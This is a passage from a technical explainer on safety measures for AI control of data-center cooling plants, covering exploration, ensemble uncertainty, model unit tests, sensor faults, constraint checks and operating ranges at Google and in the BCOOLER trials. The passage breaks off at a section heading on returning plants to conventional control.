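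Gamble and Gao write that low-confidence actions are "eliminated from consideration", which fits a cutoff better than a penalty. If they meant this literally and applied it to uncertainty about energy as well as safety, Google's filter was stricter than BCOOLER's. They may instead have been describing something like BCOOLER's safety filter, in which case the software eliminated actions only for uncertainty about whether they would stay within the limits. Or they may have compressed both steps into one sentence for general readers. MIT Technology Review reported that managers could see how confident the algorithm was, but it did not explain what the displayed confidence measured, so its report does not settle the question.

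BCOOLER had a partial safeguard for unfamiliar conditions. Its safety filter compared each action with a fixed limit, so if the networks disagreed enough about future temperatures, every action could fail the check. In that case, the controller returned the plant to conventional control. Uncertainty about energy alone could not trigger this safeguard, because it depended on disagreement about the constrained quantities.

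### Why a controller would explore

A controller that always penalized uncertainty could keep choosing A in the example. This would add data about A and make the prediction for A more certain, but it would provide little information about B. B's large penalty could therefore remain indefinitely, even if B really used only 470 kilowatts.

Exploration breaks this loop. If the controller tries B a few times and B uses close to 470 kilowatts, the networks' predictions for B move closer together at the next retraining. Once the standard deviation of those predictions has fallen below 40 kilowatts, the controller chooses B over A in normal decisions. If B turns out to use 530 kilowatts, the mean prediction rises, and the trials have wasted a little electricity.

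The BCOOLER team needed data on alternative actions because conventional control tends to make the same choices in the same conditions, so its records contain little evidence about other choices. Luo and colleagues found that their networks could not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected total energy use, although these pumps use a lot of power. One remedy was to train only on data from BCOOLER's own time in control, discarding about ten times as much data from the conventional controller. The team could not measure how much this change contributed to the final result.

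A different Google project gives more direct evidence that exploration is useful. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) reports tests in a large data center, where a controller set the fans and water valves of the air-handling units on the server floor. Before taking control, the software explored for about three hours by changing every fan speed and valve position at random. It kept each one within a range that past data had shown to be safe, and limited how far it could move in each 30-second step.

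Three models then each controlled the floor for about a day. One had learned from the three hours of random exploration, another from a week of ordinary operation (56 times as much data), and the third from three hours in which the controller always chose what looked best at the time. On a combined measure of the cost of fan power and water, the model trained on random exploration averaged 110, compared with 118 for the one trained on ordinary operation and 140 for the one trained without exploration. Conditions differed between the days, but the model trained on random exploration had the lowest cost in all four combinations of high and low server load and warmer and colder water.

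Lazic and colleagues show that Google has allowed random exploration in a live data center. But theirs was a separate controller for different equipment, and it explored for one short period within tight limits, whereas BCOOLER explored for as long as it was in control.

### How adventurous the exploration was

At one decision every five minutes, 5% is about 14 exploratory decisions a day, or a little over an hour of operation. All of them had to respect the limits on settings and pass the pessimistic safety filter. BCOOLER therefore favored some actions because their energy use was uncertain, but never because their safety was uncertain, at least as far as its networks could separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

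The worked example makes these decisions look more selective than they usually were. B's higher score gives it a clear advantage because only two actions are left. If 100,000 actions were left and their scores all lay within 100 kilowatts of one another, the best action would be at most 2.7 times as likely as the worst, so the choice would be only slightly better than a random draw from the permitted list. These figures also depend on the score being in kilowatts. The networks learned from rescaled data, and Luo and colleagues do not say whether the software converted the predictions back before it applied β. If one unit of the score stood for 200 kilowatts, B's advantage would almost disappear, at 50.1% to 49.9%.

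An exploratory action, even one chosen almost at random, would typically have changed each temperature, flow and pressure setting only a little, because most of the candidate values were close to the current ones. The numbers of pumps and towers could change more abruptly, but expert rules decided how many chillers to run.

A safety filter based on predictions also limits what the controller can learn. The controller could never try C to test whether the water would stay below 45°F. It could only approach C gradually, for example by trying an action with a predicted temperature of 44.2 ± 0.7°F, which might reduce the disagreement in predictions for similar actions. Some safe and efficient settings may therefore remain unavailable for a long time, which is a reasonable tradeoff for equipment that people depend on.

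### Did Google's system explore?

Exploration is hard to reconcile with a promise to carry out only high-confidence actions. Taken literally, the promise rules out exploratory choices such as picking B because the networks disagree about it. Yet Gao, who co-wrote the promise, has argued that the largest savings come from settings nobody has tried. In Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, an interview given after he left DeepMind to found a company, he guessed that operators had tried only about 0.00001% of the possible ways to run a modern data center. The number is rhetorical, but his argument is sound, because caution and fixed rules keep a plant within a small set of familiar settings, and there is no reason to expect the best ones to be among them.

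He also recalled standing by with plant operators at a Google site in Iowa and thinking that the AI's choices could not be right. They tried the choices anyway, and energy use dropped sharply. This shows that a setting can surprise experts and still work, but it is little evidence of whether the system was exploring. The networks may have agreed closely on an action that the people in the room found strange, in which case a confidence filter would have let it through.

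It is not publicly known whether Google's system explored while it directly controlled a plant. The best reason to think it did is that Luo and colleagues call their core algorithm similar to Google's and then immediately list a trade-off between exploration and normal selection as one of its steps. The 2017 patent also includes the optimistic ranking. The main reason for doubt is Gamble and Gao's promise, which is the only direct public statement about how Google's system treated uncertain actions. They add that they deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range at first. The growth in savings over nine months isn't evidence either way, because changing weather and server load would have given the networks new data even without deliberate exploration.

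Both accounts could be true if "high confidence" referred to safety. A controller like BCOOLER can require a margin on every predicted temperature and pressure and still try actions whose energy use is uncertain. Operators would have good reason to accept that arrangement, but Google has not said that its system worked this way.

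## When the networks agree and are wrong

An ensemble can reveal an error only if its networks make different errors. Each network's prediction is the sum of three parts:

prediction = true value + b + e

Here b is the error that all the networks share, and e is the individual error of one network, which averages zero across the ensemble. The mean prediction is therefore the true value plus b, while the standard deviation depends only on e. Suppose an action will warm the water to 45.5°F, b is −2°F, and the individual errors are around 0.3°F. The ensemble then predicts 43.5 ± 0.3°F. BCOOLER's safety filter would add one standard deviation, get 43.8°F, and allow an action that breaks a 45°F limit. Adding more networks would give a more precise estimate of the 0.3°F spread but would not reveal the 2°F shared error.

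Networks tend to share errors when they are trained on the same data, take the same inputs or have the same architecture. BCOOLER's ten networks shared all three. Training each network on its own random sample, as Evans and colleagues suggest, varies the data a little, but every sample comes from the same plant's records and has much the same gaps.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed ensembles of separately trained networks in 2017 as a simple way to measure uncertainty. In 2022, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum argued that such ensembles give properly cautious estimates in reinforcement learning only if training keeps their members independent. Even full independence may not be enough. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines a robot model whose ensemble members shared part of their network. Using fully separate networks cut the overconfidence roughly in half, but at 100 steps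 ahead, a range of one standard deviation still contained only 15% of the outcomes, when it should have contained 68%.

Architecture alone can also produce agreement. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested networks designed for data such as molecules and road maps. Separately trained networks made nearly the same predictions, and an ensemble of ten gave virtually the same results as an ensemble of five. BCOOLER used ordinary fully connected networks, so this cause doesn't apply to it, and the best-documented error its networks shared came from the data.

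### Networks that ignored the settings

Luo and colleagues began with less than a year of records from conventional control. When they changed the settings in a network's input, the prediction often did not change. The networks were predicting from the sensor readings alone, yet their prediction error was still low.

The site's fixed program uses the same settings whenever conditions are the same, so a network can predict the plant's power well from the weather, the load and the state of the equipment without learning the effect of any setting. But a controller has to predict those effects to compare 100,000 actions in the same conditions.

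In this example with invented numbers, a plant's fixed rules run a second condenser-water pump only when the load is above 600 tons. Several sensors, such as those for water flow and pump power, show how many pumps are running. In the records, the number of pumps the rules set almost always matches the number already running, so a network can estimate the pumps' power from the sensors and give almost no weight to the pump setting. Suppose all ten networks do this. The load is now 400 tons, one pump is running, and the controller evaluates starting a second, which would add 40 kilowatts.

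| Pumps in the proposed action | Actual power (kW) | Range of the ten predictions (kW) | Mean and standard deviation (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 298 to 302 | 300 ± 1.1 |
| 2 | 340 | 297 to 303 | 300 ± 1.7 |

The networks all predict that the second pump uses no extra power. The uncertainty penalty adds only 0.6 kilowatts to that prediction, so the system would choose an action that included the extra pump if it were predicted to save 1 kilowatt elsewhere. Even if that saving were real, the plant would use 39 kilowatts more than before. Random samples of the records would not help, because the setting matches the sensors in nearly every row of every sample.

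The slightly wider spread for two pumps comes from the small random weight each network still gives to the setting and is unrelated to the missing 40 kilowatts. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* warns about this kind of disagreement.

When the networks ignore a pump, the plant wastes electricity, but the same fault in a temperature prediction could be dangerous. Networks that ignored the chiller setpoint would predict the same water temperature for setpoints of 42°F and 50°F, so the safety filter would pass both or reject both.

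Other building records have the same weakness. Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021), in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, trained a standard network to predict room temperature. It fitted the training data better than their own physics-based design, yet it predicted a warmer room with the cooling on than with the heating on. They point out that people heat buildings in winter and cool them in summer, so the records contain almost no examples of the opposite. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), on AI control of data centers, likewise describes records from rule-based control as low in diversity and limited in the actions they cover.

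Gamble and Gao do not mention this problem. Google's data centers had also run on fixed rules, so their early records probably had similar gaps. The two years of AI recommendations before direct control would have helped fill those gaps, since operators were trying settings that the old rules would not have produced.

### Testing one setting at a time

Average prediction error could not reveal the fault, so Luo and colleagues wrote "model unit tests", named after the small automatic checks programmers run on pieces of code. Each test takes a recorded situation, changes one setting while keeping every other input fixed, and compares the predicted effect with the one engineers expect. One test starts with the chillers set to 42°F and moves the setpoint half a degree up or down. Another could start with two chillers running at low load and switch to one, which should save energy. Early versions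 of the model did not respond to switching from two chillers to one.

The team worked out a few dozen such relationships from the advice of cooling experts and analysis of past data. The software generated too many tests from these relationships for anyone to read the results one by one, so the team combined them into a single score. For each relationship, the software averages the gap between the predicted and expected effects and divides it by a typical size for that effect. It then averages the results over all the relationships. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to put a new model in charge of the plant. In the pump example, the networks would predict an effect of about zero where engineers expected 40 kilowatts, and the test would fail however closely the networks agreed.

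The tests only detected the problem. As a first step in fixing it, the team cut the sensor readings from 176 to 50. For each group of predictions, they started with the few settings that directly affect it, then added a handful of informative readings that were not known to confuse cause and effect. In the pump example, this would mean removing the flow and pump-power readings, so that the networks could predict the pumps' power only from the setting. The cut sometimes raised the average prediction error. The team accepted this because predicting the effects of the controller's actions mattered more than making the best possible forecast.

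Luo and colleagues also divided each network into sub-networks with different inputs. A prediction of water flow may need only the flow setpoint and a few readings near the pump, whereas a prediction of energy use needs almost every setting. With a single network, the flow prediction could have come to depend on any of dozens of irrelevant readings. In their published tests, the version with sub-networks came much closer to the expected effects.

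Even then, the networks could not learn how much energy an extra condenser-water pump uses, so the team trained only on data collected while BCOOLER was controlling the plant. This left them with little data, because the plant produced only about 300 examples a day and its managers expected the AI to match the old controller within a few weeks. Dropping the older records also removed examples of weather in which BCOOLER had not yet run.

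The remedies are sensible, but without live comparisons nobody knows how much each one improved control of the plant. The unit tests cover only relationships that somebody thought to include, and some of the expected effects came from the same records that had produced the networks' errors. The tests are most reliable for small changes near familiar conditions, but an AI controller is most useful when it finds good settings that engineers have not tried.

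Engineers can also build some of the physics into the network. Di Natale and colleagues did this by calculating the effect of heating and cooling in a separate part of the model, where more heating always makes the room warmer. On validation data, their model was about as accurate as ordinary networks. Luo and colleagues say they would like to add basic physics to BCOOLER.

Another approach is to check directly whether a situation is familiar. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) replays a year of past operation with slightly different settings and checks whether the resulting temperatures and heat flows fall between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data. This can catch an extreme value even when ten networks agree about it. But checking one quantity at a time would miss the pump problem, because a load of 400 tons and a second pump are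 each common in the records and only their combination is new.

### When the plant or its sensors change

A model can also be right when it is trained and become wrong later. Over months and years, mineral scale, dirt, corrosion and films of bacteria build up on a chiller's heat exchanger, so the chiller needs more power for the same cooling. Cleaning it restores the efficiency at once. The site's own control program can change too, and engineers revised it several times during the Trane trials.

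Ensemble disagreement is a poor detector of such changes. The weather, load and settings after a cleaning may look just like those from the week before, in which case the networks would disagree no more than they did then. BCOOLER's daily retraining would correct the networks only slowly, because one day adds little data to months of older records. If none of the inputs showed whether the heat exchanger was clean, all ten networks would learn roughly the same average of the old and new behavior, and they could agree closely on a prediction that was wrong both before and after the cleaning.

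Sensors cause similar trouble. Their readings drift slowly, then jump when a technician recalibrates them. Luo and colleagues also found sensors that were stuck on one value, jumped suddenly or gave physically impossible readings, and some that used different units from the limits they were meant to be checked against. A stuck sensor is especially hard to notice because its reading may be ordinary. A mistake in units is worse in one respect, since the filter can compare a correct prediction with a limit in different units.

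The team repaired some of the faulty historical data and dropped the rest from training. During live operation, automatic checks caught many faults, such as missing readings, but people discovered others only by watching BCOOLER closely or after the plant had switched it off. The site can also reject readings outside a plausible range, but a small, steady error can stay inside that range. *Indoor thermal comfort management* (2025) reports that its fault-detection model could reliably detect a deteriorating sensor only when the noise exceeded ±2.0°C (3.6°F).

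In one case, BCOOLER compensated for a sensor error. The sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, although the two should have nearly matched. The limit of 45°F applied to the main pipe. When the chiller's setpoint was 45°F, the main sensor read 43°F, so the water was colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned to choose 47°F, which brought the main sensor to 45°F and saved the chiller some work. A fixed rule capping the chiller setpoint at 45°F would have prevented this.

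The correction is useful only while the sensors don't change. If a technician fixes the chiller's sensor overnight, a setpoint of 47°F will then produce water at 47°F, 2°F over the limit. The networks will still predict 45°F, and they will probably agree closely, because every day of their training data shows the same offset. The main sensor will soon show the violation, but the controller might choose 47°F again until it has learned from enough new data. A careful site would return to conventional control during a recalibration and correct the old records before retraining the networks.

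The two readings alone don't show which sensor is wrong. Luo and colleagues treat the main sensor as the reference. If it were reading 2°F low, BCOOLER's correction would have made the water 2°F warmer than the operators intended, while every measurement appeared within the limit.

Rare weather is a more promising case for an ensemble, because the inputs themselves are unusual. According to *ADAPT* (2026), models of heating and cooling that learn only from data become inaccurate, and even physically implausible, when the weather falls outside their training data. Separately trained networks may well disagree in such weather, but they may also extend the same wrong trend, for example if all of them were trained on a chiller's behavior at moderate load and none on its behavior near full capacity.

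### How well disagreement detects unfamiliar conditions

In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on images and other data that they gradually corrupted. Ensembles generally held up best, although every method got worse as the corruption increased. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, point out that such tests change only the inputs, whereas cleaning a heat exchanger changes how inputs lead to outcomes.

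Khan and Šiljak tested both kinds of change with a simulated robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block. Three networks predicted the result of each push from camera images. The researchers ran 200 pairs of identical trials, changed something partway through one trial in each pair, and compared the networks' disagreement with their actual error in predicting the block's position. When the floor became slippery, the error rose to 2.79 times its normal size, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal trials went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's movement, raised disagreement by 13%.

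The cause resembles the problem of ignored settings in BCOOLER. The slipperiness affects how the block moves from one image to the next, but the networks were not using that information. Replacing the earlier images with copies of the current one changed their error by less than 3%. The training data contained only one level of friction, so the networks could predict well without accounting for it. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help if none of its members used the evidence of a change.

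Their ensemble was small and lightly trained, and a cooling plant is very different from a robot pushing a block, so the exact figures don't apply here. Disagreement was also useful under familiar conditions. Its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.56 one step ahead, but fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step, when the networks were working from their own earlier predictions. BCOOLER predicted its 15 minutes in a single step, which is closer to the one-step case. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast for networks that predict from images, with a correlation of 0.678 near the training data and 0.027 for random actions.

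The results for engineering predictions are more favorable. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* describes an ensemble of five networks trained to predict the airflow over fastback cars. The researchers then tested it on two unfamiliar body styles, with 100 cars of each. They scored detection by the chance that an unfamiliar car had a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ensemble scored 0.562 for notchbacks, which resemble fastbacks, and 0.883 for estate cars, which look quite different. The other two methods scored at most 0.719 on estate cars. But the ensemble's standard deviation grew too little on estate cars, rising by only 11% while its pressure errors rose by 35%.

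*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft landing, using the same type of score. The faults were much like those in a cooling plant and included noisy sensors, missing readings, a stuck control and gradual drift. Ensemble disagreement came fourth, with an average score of 0.720. To catch 95% of the faulty readings, it would also have flagged 64% of the normal ones.

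The best detector in that test, at 0.874, also used an ensemble, but it compared the networks' predictions with what happened next. Khan and Šiljak found that prediction error doubled on the slippery floor while disagreement fell. A cooling controller could make the same comparison every 15 minutes. If the water kept coming out 2°F warmer than predicted, something would have changed, whether or not the networks agreed. Luo and colleagues describe several checks on incoming data but no alarm based on prediction error. Such an alarm also needs a well-chosen threshold. With the strict threshold that Mittag and colleagues used, the best detector took about twice as long to raise an alarm as ensemble disagreement did.

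### Why ensembles are still worth using

Unlike measured error, disagreement between the networks is available before the controller acts. By the time a measurement shows that a prediction was wrong, the water is already too warm. An ensemble is also simple to add, since engineers only have to train the same network several times, and it warns of some unfamiliar conditions.

Engineers can also correct part of the ensemble's overconfidence. In the car study, the ensemble's typical errors were at first about three times its standard deviation. The researchers worked out a correction using only 100 other fastbacks and applied it to all three body styles. Ranges designed to contain 95% of the true values then contained about 95% for each style. A cooling team could use measured temperatures in the same way to set its safety margin. The team would need to update the correction as the plant changed,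 and the correction could not restore the effect of a setting that the networks ignored.

Uncertainty estimation was one of Google's eight safeguards, and some of the others would still work if all the networks made the same mistake. The local control system can reject a forbidden setting without predicting anything, and monitoring can detect warm water from a sensor reading. The cloud software's temperature forecasts offer less independent protection. In BCOOLER, the same ten networks produced both the predicted temperature and the margin added to it, so a shared error could make the prediction wrong and the margin too small.

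## Constraint checks in the cloud and at the data center

Gamble and Gao describe Google's two-layer verification of the AI's chosen action. The cloud software first checks the action against an internal list of safety constraints that data center operators have defined. It then sends the action to the data center, where the local control system checks it against "its own set of constraints". The equipment gets the new settings only if the action passes both checks.

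The second check can also stop errors that don't come from the AI's decisions. If a bug in the cloud software skipped the first check, or a fault garbled the instruction on its way to the site, the local control system could still reject the instruction based on its own limits. Gamble and Gao write that this leaves operators in "full control of the operating boundaries". They did not publish the list of limits for either check.

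### Limits on settings and limits on results

An action constraint limits a setting. Luo and colleagues give the example of a chiller setpoint that must be no higher than 42°F, or a ≤ 42, where a is the setpoint. The software can check a before it sends anything, so it can guarantee that the setpoint meets the limit.

An observation constraint limits future measurements. For example, a temperature sensor must not read above 45°F at any time in the coming period, or max(o₁, …, o_T) ≤ 45, where o₁ to o_T are the readings in that period. The software has to rely on predictions, with a margin for uncertainty, and even excellent predictions cannot guarantee that the constraint will hold, because the weather or the demand for cooling may change after the decision.

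Engineers can sometimes replace an observation constraint with an action constraint. To keep the water at or below 45°F, they could forbid any chiller setpoint above 45°F. But this guarantees only the setpoint, and an overloaded chiller will produce water warmer than that. The rule can also be too strict, as it would have been with BCOOLER's miscalibrated sensor.

Two-layer verification checks for forbidden settings twice but for overheating only once, because the local checks in Google's patent do not forecast anything. Only the cloud predicts whether an action that uses permitted settings will overheat the water. If that prediction is wrong, the first evidence at the site is a high temperature reading after the equipment's settings have already changed.

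### The checks at the site

Gao and colleagues describe the local checks in their patent, and the three people who wrote the 2018 announcement are among its inventors. The European application, *Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems* (2020), has a priority date of 26 April 2017, so the inventors were working on these checks at about the time Google was preparing to give the AI direct control.

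The local control system can first confirm that AI control is on, that no equipment has failed and that it is still connected to the cloud. It can then test a proposed action in four ways.

The simplest check compares each setting with an acceptable range. In the patent's example, a site is already running 10 cooling towers, the most it is allowed. If the AI proposes turning on another, the local control system classifies the action as unsafe.

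The local control system can also treat the AI's predictions as unstable if a setting has moved too fast from one proposal to the next, or if its variance over recent proposals is too high. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it is high when a setting keeps swinging up and down.

In the remaining test, the local control system checks whether the plant is fit for AI control, whatever the AI has proposed. The plant fails this test if a sensor reading is outside its acceptable range, such as a temperature above a threshold somewhere in the building. If any of the four tests fails, the plant returns to conventional control.

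Gao and colleagues also mention checking whether the AI's predictions are "simply incorrect", which would make the plant run inefficiently or wrongly. They do not explain how the local control system would detect this, although this check would be the most valuable and the hardest to build.

As elsewhere in the patents, these are possible designs. The main claim granted to Gao and colleagues requires only that the local control system check whether the proposed settings would make the plant unstable and, if so, use the default settings. The four tests appear in dependent claims, which cover optional additions.

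### Rejecting an action or correcting it

In this design, one unacceptable setting is enough to reject the whole action. The local systems at the Trane sites could instead modify an action before passing it to the equipment, although Luo and colleagues do not describe the modifications. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* proposes a specific rule, which is to replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one:

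a_safe = the safe action a′ with the smallest distance ‖a′ − a‖

Here a is the action the AI proposed. In the cooling-tower example, the nearest safe action would probably be to run 10 towers and leave the other settings unchanged.

Correction keeps the AI in control after a small mistake. But the AI may have chosen a low fan speed because 11 towers would share the cooling, and 10 towers at that speed might not cool the water enough. Which allowed action is nearest also depends on how engineers weigh a difference of one tower against a difference of one degree.

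*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, describes a controller that corrected its actions after choosing them. It had far fewer temperature violations than controllers that relied on penalties during training, and it still saved substantial power. However, its developers had also initially trained it by imitation, so the correction may not explain all of the improvement. At a site with dependable conventional control, rejecting the whole action is more cautious than correcting it, because engineers already know how the plant behaves under conventional control.

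### What each check can catch

In this example with invented numbers, a site accepts chilled-water setpoints from 42°F to 50°F. It allows a change of at most 2°F from one proposal to the next and a variance of at most 0.9 over the last six proposals.

| Last six proposed setpoints (°F) | Problem | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 49.5, 49.5, 50, 50, 50, 50.5 | The latest setpoint is above 50°F | Range |
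| 44, 44, 44, 44, 44, 46.5 | The latest setpoint jumps by 2.5°F | Rate of change |
| 44, 46, 44, 46, 44, 46 | The setpoint keeps swinging, with a variance of 1.0 | Variance |
| 48, 48, 48, 48, 48, 48 | The servers need water at 44°F | None |

The range check is best at catching obviously wrong values. If the cloud software sent a setpoint of 7, meaning 7°C, to a site that expected Fahrenheit, the local control system would reject it. A sudden jump might follow a bad sensor reading or an overnight retraining that produced a faulty model. Swings can occur when two actions have almost equal scores and tiny changes in the readings make the controller alternate between them. The site can catch all of these problems without any information about the networks.

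A slow drift is harder to catch. If the AI raised the setpoint by 0.1°F every five minutes, it would go from 44°F to 49°F in a little over four hours without failing any of the three checks on settings.

The checks can also stop good actions. When the weather turns cold enough for free cooling, the best action may be a large change, which a strict rate limit would block, returning the plant to its old rules.

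In the last row, a steady 48°F is an ordinary setpoint but wrong for the conditions. The sensor check might end AI control, but only after the setpoint had made the building too warm.

### Plausible settings that are wrong

Range checks miss many wrong settings because the ranges have to cover every season and load. Before its other limits applied, BCOOLER's cooling-tower setpoint could be anywhere from 40°F to 100°F and its chiller setpoints from 40°F to 52°F. A check against those ranges alone would miss almost any mistake a working model was likely to make.

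A combination of settings can also be wrong even when each setting is acceptable on its own, as with three chillers and a single pump. The patent's range check tests each setting separately. BCOOLER's limits could cover combinations, but only those someone had anticipated.

Engineers could catch more of these errors by limiting the AI to what an experienced operator would do, but they would also lose some of its best ideas. Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI* quotes Gao on settings that Google's engineers had not considered. One was to reduce the flow of water that carries heat out of the cooling system, although conventional logic favored increasing it.

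Peter Pellerzi, an engineer on Google's data center construction team, describes a similar example in the Google podcast episode *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*. He watched the AI turn down a chiller for no obvious reason. After a while, it raised the fan and pump speeds a little and got the same cooling for less power, because it had accounted for the weather expected two hours later. A local check with no weather forecast could not distinguish this from a mistake, and the same settings would be a mistake if the forecast were wrong.

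Some errors are easier to prevent inside the model. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* recommends building in relationships that should go in only one direction, such as a rule that more coolant flow never reduces the power used for cooling. This would stop a network from learning a false pattern and recommending settings that are based on it but still fall within every limit. Engineers have to choose these relationships carefully, because this rule would be wrong for the whole plant in Pellerzi's example, where faster pumps and fans reduced total power by reducing the chiller's load.

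Another option is to watch the AI before letting it act. *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes a "shadow mode" for future deployments, in which a controller computes decisions from live data, but the software only records them for comparison with those of the existing control system. It has no results yet. Shadow mode would have exposed the steady 48°F in the table as a disagreement with the conventional rules, but it would have flagged the water-flow idea too, and a log cannot show what would have happened if the plant had used the AI's settings. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* recommends testing controllers in a detailed simulation, which does predict the outcome, but only as well as the simulation matches the plant. The BCOOLER team did not have an accurate simulation.

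### How hard it was to write the limits down

A constraint check catches only the problems its list covers, and the list for the Trane trials took a lot of work. Luo and colleagues drew up BCOOLER's 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints from their earlier experience and long discussions with Trane and the facility managers. The managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a particular situation, but they had never needed to write down in advance, in mathematical form, everything that could be wrong.

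One of the observation constraints shows the difficulty:

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) × (o₁ − l₂))))

Here t₁ is a measured temperature. The other symbols are a mix of measurements and values chosen by the manager, some of which can change over time. Luo and colleagues do not explain the constraint's purpose, but it has the form of a sliding limit that becomes stricter as o₁ rises.

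Suppose o₁ is the outdoor temperature, and the manager wants a target water temperature that falls steadily from 50°F when it is 60°F outside to 44°F when it is 80°F outside. The water may be up to 3°F warmer than the target but never above 52°F. On a 70°F day the target is 47°F and the limit is 50°F. On a 90°F day the target stays at 44°F and the limit is 47°F. The software needs every number, not just an instruction like "colder water on hot days", and a mistake in any number changes the limit.

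Limits that are reasonable separately can also conflict. In another invented example, each running chiller needs at least 1,200 gallons of condenser water a minute, one pump may carry at most 2,000, and the manager has ruled out a second pump during maintenance. If the load requires two chillers, they need 2,400 gallons a minute and no action satisfies all the limits. In the trials, BCOOLER sometimes produced no action at all. The team traced the problem to conflicting constraints and had to work out with Trane which constraints the plant really needed.

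Other limits left BCOOLER with some actions but ruled out good ones. The team regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the conventional controller. Several times they found that the conventional controller took an action that BCOOLER would also have taken if its constraints had allowed it. They worked with Trane to relax those limits. Some observation constraints were so tight that both controllers violated them.

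The conventional controller's record is decent evidence that a prohibited move is safe, but it covers that move only in combination with the particular settings the old rules used. Once the limit is removed, the AI can combine the move with different settings.

The errors that Luo and colleagues describe were mostly limits that were too strict, which are easier to find than missing ones. A limit that is too strict can leave the AI with an empty list of actions or rule out a move that the old controller makes, and both are hard to overlook. A missing limit lets the AI take actions that nobody meant to allow, and people may not notice until it takes one. The team might therefore have removed most of the unnecessary limits while some important ones were still missing.

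Giving the AI fewer things to control also helped. At the Trane sites, the order in which the chillers start and stop can change only every few weeks, and the plant has to balance their running hours over a similar period. BCOOLER looked 15 minutes ahead, so the team did not let it control the order. The AI therefore could not get this setting wrong, and the team needed no formula to prevent it.

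Google's operators may have had an easier job, because the data-center system had fewer constraints than BCOOLER. They had also vetted the AI's recommendations before direct control began, and could have used each one they refused to identify a limit to write down. Gamble and Gao do not say whether anyone did so.

### How independent the two layers are

Gamble and Gao say that operators defined the cloud list but do not say who wrote the local one. If the same people wrote both, the second check gives less protection than it seems to.

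Suppose each layer misses 1 in 100 dangerous actions. If the misses are unrelated, both layers miss the same action only 1 time in 10,000. But if half of each layer's misses happen because nobody thought of the danger, so the limit is absent from both lists, then both layers miss at least 1 dangerous action in 200, which is 50 times as many. These numbers are invented, but they show how shared gaps can cancel most of the benefit of checking twice.

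Even if the two lists are identical, the local copy would catch an instruction that a software fault or a garbled message had changed, because those errors affect the cloud system and not the site's copy. It would not catch an operator's mistaken belief that 48°F water was acceptable.

Constraint lists written by different people would have different gaps. For example, the local limits could come from the equipment manufacturers and from protections that the site had before it had any AI. But if the local limits were stricter than the cloud limits, the AI would repeatedly propose actions that the site rejected, and the plant would keep dropping out of AI control. Engineers would soon want to make the lists agree. A sensible compromise is to make the cloud limit stricter than the local one, such as a maximum of 45°F in the cloud and 47°F at the site, so that the local check acts only when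 something has gone wrong upstream.

The two layers may also depend on the same sensors. If a faulty sensor makes a hot room appear cool, the cloud software and the local control system can both accept an unsafe action. Lazic and colleagues reduced this risk in Google's separate server-floor controller by using the median reading from a group of nearby sensors. If five sensors read 70, 70, 71, 71 and 95°F, their mean is 75.4°F but their median is 71°F, so one failed sensor has little effect. The median does not help if most of the sensors are wrong in the same direction.

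### Google's narrower operating range

Google also restricted the AI to part of the plant's possible settings. Gamble and Gao write that they deliberately chose "a narrower operating regime" to put safety and reliability first, trading off some energy savings. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured. They did not publish the range or estimate the savings they gave up.

A narrow range of allowed setpoints limits the damage from mistakes that pass the other checks. Suppose the servers need chilled water at 44°F. If the AI may choose any setpoint from 40°F to 52°F, a mistaken setpoint can be up to 8°F too warm. With a range of 43°F to 46°F, it can be at most 2°F too warm. This protection does not depend on the networks' estimates of their own uncertainty. The networks may also be more accurate in a narrow range, if it covers the settings that appear most often in their training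 data.

The disadvantage is that the range may exclude the best setting. In the same example, if 41°F water would save the most energy on a winter day, the AI could not choose it. But Google's range evidently included settings that the old rules did not usually produce, because Fuenffinger praised the AI for producing "colder than normal water" in winter. Gamble and Gao called the range narrower, but it is unclear what they were comparing it with.

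Lazic and colleagues explained in more detail how they kept each fan and valve within its safe range. Where past data did not exist, they suggested starting with a cautious range and expanding it gradually. They capped the change in each step because large changes may wear out the hardware. During normal control, their software calculated each new setting as

new setting = old setting + Δ × tanh(z)

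and then cut off anything outside the safe range. Δ is the largest permitted change, and z is a number that the software adjusts to find the best setting. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so no value of z can move the setting by more than Δ. The controller therefore could not propose a setting that was out of range or a change that was too large.

However, keeping each fan and valve within its safe range does not make every combination of settings safe. Past data might include slow fans on days when the servers had little work, and nearly closed valves on days when the water was especially cold. Both settings would then be within their ranges, even though the plant had never used them together on a hot, busy day.

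## Returning the plant to conventional control: failover and operator override

Constraint checks cannot catch every bad combination of settings, and some failures, such as a broken network link, do not involve the settings at all. When the AI can no longer run the plant safely, conventional control has to take over. Four of the eight safeguards that Gamble and Gao list concern this handover: automatic failover, smooth transfer, the rules and heuristics that serve as backup, and human override. The integration patent by Gao and colleagues and the BCOOLER paper by Luo and colleagues describe the handover in more detail.

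### Routes out of AI control

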